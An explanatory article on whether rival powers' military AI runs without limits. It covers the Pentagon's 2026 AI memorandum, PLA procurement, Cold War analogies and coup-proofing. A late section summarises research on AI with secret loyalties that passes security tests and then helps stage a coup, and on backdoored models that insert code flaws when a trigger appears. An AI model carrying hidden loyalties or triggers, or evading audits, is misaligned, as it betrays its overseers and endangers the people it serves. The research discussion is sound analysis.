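# Would a rival power's military and intelligence AI run without restrictions?

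## What it means for a military AI to be restricted

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, find targets, steer drones, translate intercepted messages and look for ways into foreign computer networks. Governments have not settled how far to limit such systems. In the United States, the debate often centers on the claim that a state that limits its AI for safety will lose to a rival that does not. The rival is usually China and sometimes Russia.

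In a typical exchange in September 2026, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, rejected a call for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. The call had come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Stanley replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and President Trump argued that China would gain from American restrictions. China makes much the same accusation against the United States. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) quoted Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, who in March condemned "the unrestricted application of AI by the military", referring to the United States.

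### Four meanings of "unrestricted"

Calling a military AI "unrestricted" can mean four different things: it does not obey its operator, it obeys but its operator allows it to do more, it lacks the refusals of a consumer product, or nobody has capped its capabilities. Any of these can be true without the others, and not all of them help the state that owns the system.

A military AI can be unrestricted in the sense that it disobeys its operator. Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its operator intends, whoever the operator is and whatever the operator wants. Chinese official texts more often use the term controllability, meaning the operator's ability to direct, correct and stop a system. A drone swarm that keeps attacking after its commander has recalled it is neither aligned nor controllable. The same is true of a spying program that is ordered to copy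 files from one ministry but breaks into a hospital in a neutral country because the route was open. No government wants its AI to disobey, though a government in a hurry may accept more risk of it. In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum does not define alignment, and the phrase may refer to agreement between offices as much as to the behaviour of models.

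Permission is a separate matter, and means what the operator's laws, orders or contracts allow an AI system to do. Suppose two armies own the same drone with the same software. One army requires a person to approve every shot, which puts a human in the loop. The other lets the drone choose and fire while a person watches and can step in (on the loop), or leaves people out once the drone is in the air (out of the loop). Both drones obey their operators, but the second army allows more. In intelligence work, the obvious example is surveillance of a whole population, which a system could carry out while doing exactly what its buyer asked. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined purchase requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and found requests for facial recognition, software that identifies people by their gait, and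 tools that recover deleted data.

The best-known American quarrel over military AI also concerned permission. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, Dawn recounts. Hegseth's January memorandum had already ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, a term that prevents suppliers from setting limits beyond those in the law. A more recent limit on permitted actions came from Trump and Xi Jinping, who agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Involve" could describe a person who approves each strike or one who watches a screen, and an agreement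 in those words would not limit how capable the AI may become.

Companies also restrict consumer chatbots by training them to refuse certain requests, and often by adding filters that block questions or answers. A weapons engineer who asks such a chatbot how to improve a warhead may be refused. So may an intelligence analyst who is trying to prevent a bombing and needs a summary of a bomb-making manual from a seized phone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was referring to this kind of restriction when he complained that Claude models carry a "different policy preference" that could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, as The Decoder reported in *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Suppliers can adapt their products for government customers. During the dispute over what national security customers could do with Anthropic's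 models, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for such customers.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) draws a useful distinction between refusals and permissions, which are easy to confuse because the same company usually sets both in a commercial product. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. It lists control over a model's refusals and use limits as one element of a state's authority over military AI, and control over the final approval of an action as another. An army could remove every refusal from a model and still require an officer to sign off on each proposed strike. It could also keep an officer in the loop but find that a supplier's training had determined which options the officer saw.

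Finally, a restriction could limit capability, through the use of a weaker model, the removal of hacking skills, or a rule against training systems beyond a certain size. The Pentagon's current policy is the opposite. The January memorandum calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. In intelligence, the closest public example is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Current and former officials described tests of its potential to break into highly protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper report that the website ChinaTechNews republished. The officials also said that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was keeping its access to Anthropic's products despite the ban on the company. A rule on permitted actions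 can restrict such a model without reducing its capability.

In the argument about disarmament, restricted AI means AI whose capabilities or permitted actions somebody has deliberately limited. A state that merely lacks a capability has not given it up. The United States has barred exports of Nvidia's most popular AI chips to China since September 2022. A senior colonel at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology told Reuters, in an investigation that The Jerusalem Post carried in 2025, that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". If a lack of chips has weakened Chinese military AI, the cause is American policy rather than a Chinese decision to limit it.

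The claim that the unrestricted side wins seems stronger for some of the four meanings than for others. A swarm that ignores its recall order is a danger to its owner. Dropping refusals is useful, but both sides can do it, so it probably gives neither a lasting advantage. Wider permissions may well save time, since the system doesn't have to wait for a person's approval, and a more capable model is an advantage on almost any account. Stanley was answering a proposal about the pace of capability, while Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon was about permission, and we can infer little about a rival's conduct on one from its conduct on the other.

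### A chatbot that avoids politics and helps with targeting

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models the PLA seems to favour, shows how an AI system can be tightly restricted in one use and loosely restricted in another. Its public chatbot declines to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or changes the subject, as Chinese rules for public AI services require. Yet the investigation in The Jerusalem Post found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek models, against one that mentioned Alibaba's rival Qwen. Beihang University, which has a long record in military aviation research, filed a patent that uses DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms against small, slow, low-flying targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human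 planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes their parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them. Some of its chatbot's political caution comes from filters on the public service, which are not included in the download. Some is trained into the model itself. A military laboratory can train that caution out or ignore it, since choosing which of six drones to intercept first does not involve censored topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Military orders, which are separate from the model, determine whether the resulting system may fire.

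Claude is roughly the opposite. It will discuss Tiananmen or the failings of American presidents with anyone who asks, but Anthropic has refused to let the US military use it in fully autonomous weapons. DeepSeek would therefore seem the more restricted model to someone comparing their chat answers, though Claude might well seem so to someone comparing military contracts.

### Who gives the orders

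Alignment and permission both depend on who the operator is, and in China that is ultimately the Communist Party. The PLA pledges allegiance to the Party (Li, 2022), while the armies of liberal democracies owe theirs to a constitution. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. It normally has seven members, but Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that purges had left only two by October 2026, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his name investigating other officers. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported Zhang's promotion that month to the Politburo, which until then had no military members left.

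Operational orders go from the Commission to regional theatre commands and then to units. The army, navy, air force and rocket force mainly plan, train and equip, and Xi's 2015 reforms took them out of the operational chain, according to Asia Society. So the service that buys an AI system may not be the body that decides how to use it in a war.

The Party also exercises control within military units, as Lim (2026) describes in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* Political officers serve from the company upwards, and at regimental level and above they are called political commissars. A commissar is a uniformed officer, equal in standing to the military commander, who carries out Party policy, enforces discipline, runs political education, and looks after morale and welfare. Regiments and larger formations also have a Party committee, whose standing committee of about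 five or six people settles all "major issues". The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy. The commander then carries out the military decisions and the commissar the political ones. In an emergency the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards, though Lim concedes that the definition of an emergency is vague.

Analysts differ on how shared leadership between commanders and political commissars affects a fighting force. T2COM (2025), the US Army's training and modernisation command, says it builds cohesion and a common purpose but also creates a weakness that American forces could exploit. Lim cites some scholars who think commissars have always ranked below commanders in practice, though he calls the evidence uncertain. A Chinese unit that wants to use a new AI system in a new way probably needs permission from a committee backed by Party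 discipline, and an outsider who reads only the published law will miss this requirement.

The intelligence services are a second set of operators. China's main civilian service is the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and hunts spies at home. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and much of the country's domestic political surveillance. The PLA has its own intelligence staff under the Central Military Commission and, since 2024, a Cyberspace Force that took over the military's hacking and network defence. Russia has three main services. The Federal Security Service (FSB) handles domestic security and counter-intelligence, with some operations abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) runs civilian espionage. The GRU, the military intelligence directorate, belongs to the General Staff, while the FSB and SVR answer directly to the president. Neither country separates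 military, intelligence and police work quite as an American reader would expect. Probasco and colleagues, for instance, found tools for internal security among the PLA's purchase requests.

### What outsiders can see

Most public knowledge of Chinese military AI comes from paperwork. Probasco and colleagues worked from more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests for proposals, published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are good evidence of what parts of the PLA want, and so of what somebody there expects to be allowed to do. For example, an officer who requests deepfake software presumably does not think they are forbidden. The requests are much weaker evidence of what the PLA has, because it published them largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, many of the budgets were small, and the set contains no major weapons systems. The requests are no longer online, and the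 researchers withheld citations to the individual documents, so others cannot easily check their reading.

Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence, because they show that an organisation has won the work. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco and her co-authors work, also collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years and found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one. But an award does not show that any brigade has a working system. Patents are weaker evidence of deployment, because an inventor can file one for a machine that nobody ever builds. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and could not establish whether all the products existed, and how far China has deployed them is a state secret.

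Official newspapers, especially the *PLA Daily*, publish officers' arguments about doctrine and the Party's instructions to the troops. They show what the leadership wants officers to believe, and an article on human control of weapons may describe a rule, an aspiration or a worry about what units are already doing. Captured weapons are more reliable evidence. Technicians who take apart a Russian drone in Ukraine can identify its processor and sometimes work out whether it could finish an attack after losing its radio link, but they cannot recover the orders on when to use that function. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so there is hardly any wreckage from its own operations to examine.

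The best public evidence on intelligence services comes from detected intrusions. When an AI company finds state hackers on its service, it can learn from its logs what they asked for, what the model refused and how they got round the refusal. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such logs. The published cases therefore over-represent careless hackers and those who use foreign products.

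Military software is hard to observe from outside. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a congressional commission that satellite imagery helps count ships but shows little about programs that run inside a headquarters, and that there was little public information on AI systems actually in PLA service. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, pointed out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China runs models it does not release, so the gap with American systems could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

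Public evidence is scarcest on whether military AI systems obey their operators. Tenders can show what a military wants, and a wrecked drone can show what it was built to do. But only test results and accident reports would show how often a Chinese or Russian military system does something its operator did not intend, and armed forces seldom publish those. The United States also keeps secrets, and Hegseth's memorandum refers to a classified annex, but the American argument over who may limit a military model took place in press releases and television interviews. If a Chinese laboratory has had the same argument with the PLA, the public would probably not know.

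## The view that rivals will field AI without limits

Few of the people who expect China or Russia to run military AI without limits rely on direct evidence about Chinese or Russian systems. They reason from what helps win wars and what an authoritarian government can do without being held to account. In its fullest form, their argument is that speed decides modern wars and every limit slows a military down. On this view, a government with no independent courts, free press or reluctant suppliers loses nothing at home by dropping its limits, and because it works in secret, foreigners cannot verify a promise to keep them. A state that limits its own AI would therefore restrain only itself.

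### How the argument works

"Speed" in this argument refers both to combat, where seconds matter, and to development, where months do. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave senators a combat example in May 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He described an interceptor in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile releases decoys. If an officer took 60 of those seconds to confirm the target, the interceptor would have 30 left. Michael also put the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so a six-month delay for safety work would use up at least half of it, provided China did not delay as well.

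Limits on military and intelligence AI can slow its deployment and use. Human approval takes time during an attack, testing takes time before a system enters service, and a supplier's terms can rule out a use altogether. But some limits hinder far more than others. A ban on using AI to watch the population doesn't hinder a missile crew. Testing may even save time later, since soldiers who don't trust a targeting program will check its results by hand.

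The claim that rivals face no political consequences rests on a contrast with the United States, where commanders answer to courts, Congress and reporters. In February 2026 an American strike in Iran hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. Planners had used an AI targeting system, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Michael, a Pentagon official, declined to comment on the strike at a conference months later. A Chinese official would hardly expect a Chinese newspaper to ask about such a strike. But a free press does not guarantee an answer, since the United States had still not released the findings of its investigation.

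Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting work for the security services when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared. Since then, he said, it has been safe to assume that the PLA and the intelligence services will use any commercial technology that helps them. Ma dropped out of sight in late 2020 after criticising China's financial regulators. The episode is good evidence that the Party punishes businessmen who defy it, but it does less to show that any of them had been refusing military work.

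Having no companies that object may also be a smaller advantage than it looks. Michael told the senators that Anthropic's terms obstructed battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons, but that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon lost a supplier and had some months of disruption because one company refused, but American forces still had AI.

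The point about secrecy is harder to answer. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, considered how a ban on autonomous weapons might work. It concluded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, that states had no feasible way to show one another whether a weapon was autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and no army would want to grant it. Even a successful inspection might prove little, since an army could install different software the next day.

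The commissioners described one part of the problem, the automation of nuclear launch, as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Suppose two states score 3 each if both keep their limits and 2 each if both drop them. If only one drops its limits, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each state then scores higher by dropping its limits, whether the rival keeps its own (4 instead of 3) or drops them (2 instead of 1). So both drop their limits and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by keeping them.

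But the commissioners also wrote that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. That fits what game theorists call an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma in these numbers, where a trusting rival is easier to exploit. In an assurance game, a state that drops its limits alone scores less than 3, perhaps because an automated launch system could start a war by mistake. Each state then does best to keep its limits for as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Treating all military AI as a single race hides the difference between faster drones, which may well fit the prisoner's dilemma, and nuclear launch, which probably fits the assurance game.

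### Who holds this view

The most official version of this claim came from the commission, which found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing and using autonomous weapons. It wrote that in Russia and China such procedures were "secret, if they exist at all." Neither country had published anything like Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012 and requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service.

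The lack of a published equivalent is a real difference, though an unpublished rule can still bind soldiers. The commission went further and wrote that competitors had shown they were unlikely to follow the same ethical and legal standards. It cited Russia's use in Syria of poorly performing ground robots with limited autonomy, and China's export of armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its maker advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These examples are weak evidence because the robots' poor performance suggests haste or poor engineering and the advertisement shows what a company hopes to sell, but neither shows what orders Russian or Chinese units are given.

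The commission also expected little from treaties. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission thought a ban would deny the weapons to the United States and its allies but have no effect on their adversaries. In the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the commission's report "shocking and frightening" and said the commission could cause such weapons to spread. The commission was less consistent than either account suggests, because it also urged Washington to seek promises from Moscow and Beijing that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It thought those promises could be stabilising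 even though nobody could verify them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the argument from weapons to AI development as a whole in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that AI far more capable than people would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he worried that China would steal the most advanced American models. He did not conclude that the United States should ignore safety, and argued that a country with a two-year lead could slow down at a dangerous moment, which it might not dare to do with a lead of two months.

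Amodei, whose call for slower progress Stanley rejected, fears China at least as much as the officials do. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, tries to map the risks of powerful AI. In passages quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, with an autocratic government that operates "a high-tech surveillance state". He added, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." In a later essay he compared a nation with AI fighting one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and he called for tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic argued similarly in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it also has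 a commercial interest in those controls.

Yet Amodei would keep some limits whatever China does. According to The Decoder's summary of his position in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Aschenbrenner's reasoning helps explain how a person can fear China and still ask for a slowdown. He argues that the point of a lead is to have time to be careful. Pentagon officials also want the lead, but they see any deliberate slowdown as a way to lose it.

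Those officials seldom claim outright that China's military AI has no limits. MeriTalk quoted Stanley on "a big difference between the Chinese approach to AI and the U.S. approach", but he went on to praise the Pentagon's relationship with America's leading AI companies. Michael came closer at the May hearing. He accused China of "distilling" American models, which means training new models on their answers, and of "taking off the guard rails" so that people could use the copies for cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Others have raised similar worries about DeepSeek, and a ChinaTalk interview with Amodei discussed its production of information about bioweapons. This is a serious concern about who might misuse an open-weight model, but it is about whether models refuse dangerous requests, and the Pentagon also wants models that do not refuse its own requests.

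### The Pentagon memorandum of January 2026

Defense Secretary Hegseth issued orders based on the race argument on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy for the Department of War was one of three coordinated memoranda he released that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. In the strategy, Hegseth refers to an "AI arms race" and "AI-enabled adversaries" but does not name China or Russia, or claim that a rival's AI runs without limits. He writes that the United States is already ahead and must build on its lead, and that "speed wins" because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future.

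In that passage, Hegseth ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither. He orders monthly reports on how quickly the Pentagon's main AI projects deploy their systems, but sets no measure of how often those systems do something their operators did not intend. Officials who follow the memorandum will therefore know a lot about delays and perhaps much less about errors. The two risks are also hard to compare in general, because a mistake by a program that drafts contracts does far less harm than a mistake by one that selects targets.

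Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, hiring, test and evaluation, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board was to meet monthly under Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules set by the Pentagon rather than by Congress. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is a department policy, so the board might be able to waive it.

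In a speech three days later, Hegseth said that his department now treated barriers to testing and contracting as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of these barriers were probably worth removing. For example, repeating a security approval that another office has already granted protects nobody. But testing itself should be kept, because it is how an army finds out whether a weapon will respond correctly to commands.

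Officials had 180 days to put the "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the term means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, with no stricter standard for autonomy. The article noted that Hegseth had not rescinded the department's stated preference for human control, but that commanders could interpret it differently or ignore it. It also found that his strategy had much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which emphasised rapid adoption of commercial models as well. Hegseth's main change was to list ethics and "responsible AI" among the barriers to adoption.

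The 2021 commission thought Russia and China might field untested systems, so it wanted the United States to keep testing its own rigorously and to discuss the danger with both countries. It warned that pressure to field systems quickly could favour designs that leave people too little time to oversee an attack. Five years later, Hegseth drew the opposite lesson, citing a race with adversaries as a reason to waive requirements, including those for testing.

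The effect on weapons rules became clearer in May 2026, when Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael whether those rules were keeping up with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group develops and fields uncrewed systems, and its budget was to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael replied that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of "what's possible by the adversary" and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. His phrase refers to what China could do, which is much easier to establish than what it does. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports that Trump had shelved an executive order on AI for fear that more regulation would weaken the country against rivals such as China. In June Trump told Hegseth to issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons.

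Fear of rivals was not the only reason officials opposed limits on AI. Hegseth also objected to what he called "social ideology" in AI models, and the administration disliked regulation for reasons unrelated to China. The administration still kept several limits and did not treat every human check as a handicap. Trump's June memorandum requires systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Michael later said that "appropriate human judgment at every level" was necessary. The Cipher Brief reported that the National Security Agency signed a revised contract with Anthropic that omits "any lawful use" and restricts the processing of data on American citizens.

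### Soviet germs, bombers and missiles

The best historical support for the view is the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969 without waiting for Moscow to do the same. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

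In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished American scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments grasped the scale of the weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. As the race argument predicts, one side gave up a weapon, the other signed a promise and broke it, and secrecy hid the breach for well over a decade.

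Some of the people in the Soviet programme who broke the Biological Weapons Convention thought they were keeping up with the United States, which had in fact stopped developing such weapons. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991.

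American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, by contrast, were too high. In the mid-1950s, intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. The Soviet air force seems to have strengthened that impression at a Moscow air show in 1955 by flying the same few aircraft past more than once. U-2 spy planes began to cross Soviet territory in 1956, and their photographs undermined the estimate. The real force stayed below 200. In the meantime, fear of a "bomber gap" had helped the US Air Force win more money for its own bombers.

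Fears of a "missile gap" followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American forecasts allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was probably four, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

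The West misjudged Soviet willingness in the case of the germ programme and Soviet capability in the case of the bomber and missile gaps. Anyone who expects China to break a promise about military AI can fairly cite Biopreparat, but it is a much worse guide to how much working AI China has. On that question the 1950s are a reason for caution, because secrecy and boasting made a weak force look strong. Aerial and satellite photographs eventually corrected the count of bombers and missiles, but there is hardly any equivalent check for software.

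### Missing scruple and missing control

The weak step in the race argument is to assume that a state with no scruples about whom it harms will also fail to control its weapons. A government could care nothing for foreign civilians and still insist that no drone fires without an order.

Courts, newspapers and objecting companies mostly enforce moral limits on AI. Without them, an army can still have practical reasons to restrict it. An officer who must approve each strike may save a school, but he may also stop an autonomous swarm from attacking his own side's ships, or from hitting an American destroyer when his government wants to avoid war. Anthropic gave a practical reason when it refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough". A Chinese general with no interest in human rights could fully accept that argument.

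Sverdlovsk is a good example of the difference. The Soviet state had few scruples about the treaty, but it wanted to keep control of its anthrax and guarded its laboratories closely. It lost that control, by most accounts because workers at the plant had failed to replace a filter, and the anthrax killed people in one of its own cities.

None of this proves that an authoritarian government will keep people in the loop. In a footnote to its chapter summary, NSCAI raises the possibility that leaders would automate nuclear launch because they trust machines more than humans to carry out the order. They would do so mainly to gain control, not because of the speed of war or contempt for the law. The same government might demand more human approvals than the United States for one weapon and fewer for another.

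## The view that authoritarian states need AI that obeys

People who doubt that China or Russia would field uncontrolled AI usually point to the interests of those countries' leaders. A dictator has at least as much reason as an elected leader to want weapons that follow his orders, because he could lose a war or his position if they disobeyed. This argument is about alignment and controllability, and doesn't establish which actions he would permit the AI to take.

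### Weapons that ignore orders

The military reason applies to any government. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that merely believing in a race could lead competitors to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. He had earlier warned that countries that rush like this endanger themselves as much as their opponents, according to CNAS (2019).

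Software makes the danger worse because every copy has the same fault. Suppose an army trains its drones to recognise enemy vehicles from photographs taken in summer, then launches 1,000 of them over snow. If the program mistakes a snow-covered friendly truck for a missile launcher, all 1,000 drones will make that mistake. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives a real example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that a force that drops basic safety checks when it evaluates AI endangers its own personnel as well as civilians.

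How much reliability an army wants depends on the weapon. A general might accept that one cheap drone in 20 hits the wrong target, provided his own troops are far away, but he would hardly accept that error rate from a system that warns of nuclear attack. Scharre thinks states have good reason to test their AI properly, but he fears they will field it untested anyway.

### Armies designed to prevent coups

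Autocrats also want control because their own soldiers might overthrow them, a danger most elected leaders don't face. Political scientists call precautions against such a takeover "coup-proofing". James Quinlivan described the usual methods in a 1999 study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own community, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and set several security agencies to watch the officers and one another. These measures made it hard for an officer to gather enough troops to seize the capital without being noticed.

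In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge examined how precautions against coups affect an army at war. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, keeps decisions in the capital and discourages commanders from talking to each other. He also limits large exercises because they look much like preparations for a coup. Saddam Hussein's army fought poorly in the early years of its war with Iran partly because of these precautions. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed them for some units, which then trained together and did far better in 1988.

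A ruler who fears a coup would have good reason to guard against armed AI as he does against armed officers. He would want a drone squadron to follow a general's order to attack an enemy ship but refuse the same general's order to attack the presidential palace, so plain obedience would not satisfy him. Engineers could program the drones to stay away from the capital, or require a code that only the ruler's staff hold, much as the United States has fitted electronic locks to nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The ruler could also split the drones between rival commands so that no general controls them all.

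These measures are all deliberate restrictions, and each could hurt him in a war. A drone waiting for a code is useless if the enemy jams its link to the capital. Nuclear planners call this the always/never dilemma, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in her summary of a podcast interview with Scharre. A weapon should always work when leaders authorise its use and never work when they haven't. Saddam's choices suggest that a ruler who mainly fears his generals will lean towards "never", then shift towards "always" once he is losing to a foreign army.

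### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry that AI, like a military officer, could hide its allegiance. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research group Forethought, considers systems much more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It distinguishes singular loyalty, where developers make a system obey one person or a small group, from secret loyalty, where the system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A dictator would presumably want his army's AI to be singularly loyal to him and fear that it was secretly loyal to a rival.

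In Davidson and colleagues' main example, the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and no human colleague is close enough to the work to report it. The new model then helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. The army later buys one of its descendants, which behaves well in every security test but helps stage a coup after deployment. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the most likely culprits, but they also mention officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Auditors might miss the loyalty because the company has better AI than they do, or because it won't let them see the training data.

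Nobody is known to have built such a system for an army. According to the report, secretly putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult today, and the deception researchers have trained into models so far is basic and easy to discover. The report also distinguishes secret loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model do a fixed thing when it receives a rare input. In the best-known demonstration of a backdoor, in 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

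A backdoor alone could endanger a ruler, because a plotter who can ground the palace guard's drones for an hour doesn't need to make them fight for him. An army that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy that its developer cannot alter, but inspectors cannot yet rule out a hidden trigger by examining the model's billions of numbers. The Pentagon has the same problem, but an autocrat has more people to suspect. A leader who has purged most of his high command, as Xi has, seems unlikely to trust a supplier's assurance that a model has no hidden trigger.

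Davidson and colleagues write that the risk of a coup using military AI exists under any political system, though they designed their remedies for democracies. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator might be willing to apply both rules to his generals but not to himself.

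### Wars the ruler did not choose

Losing control of a weapon could also start or widen a war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control of its forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not know that it has crossed its adversary's red line. More obedient AI should make accidental escalation rarer, but it offers little protection against inadvertent escalation. A naval drone could follow an American submarine exactly as ordered and still convince Washington that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

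Authoritarian governments have reason to fear a war that goes badly. Argentina's military rulers lost the Falklands War in June 1982, and a civilian president had replaced them by the end of 1983. Chinese specialists seem well aware that AI could add to the danger. Sam Bresnick, who also worked on the study of PLA purchase requests, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. According to CSET, he found that many of China's defence experts worry that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly even nuclear escalation.

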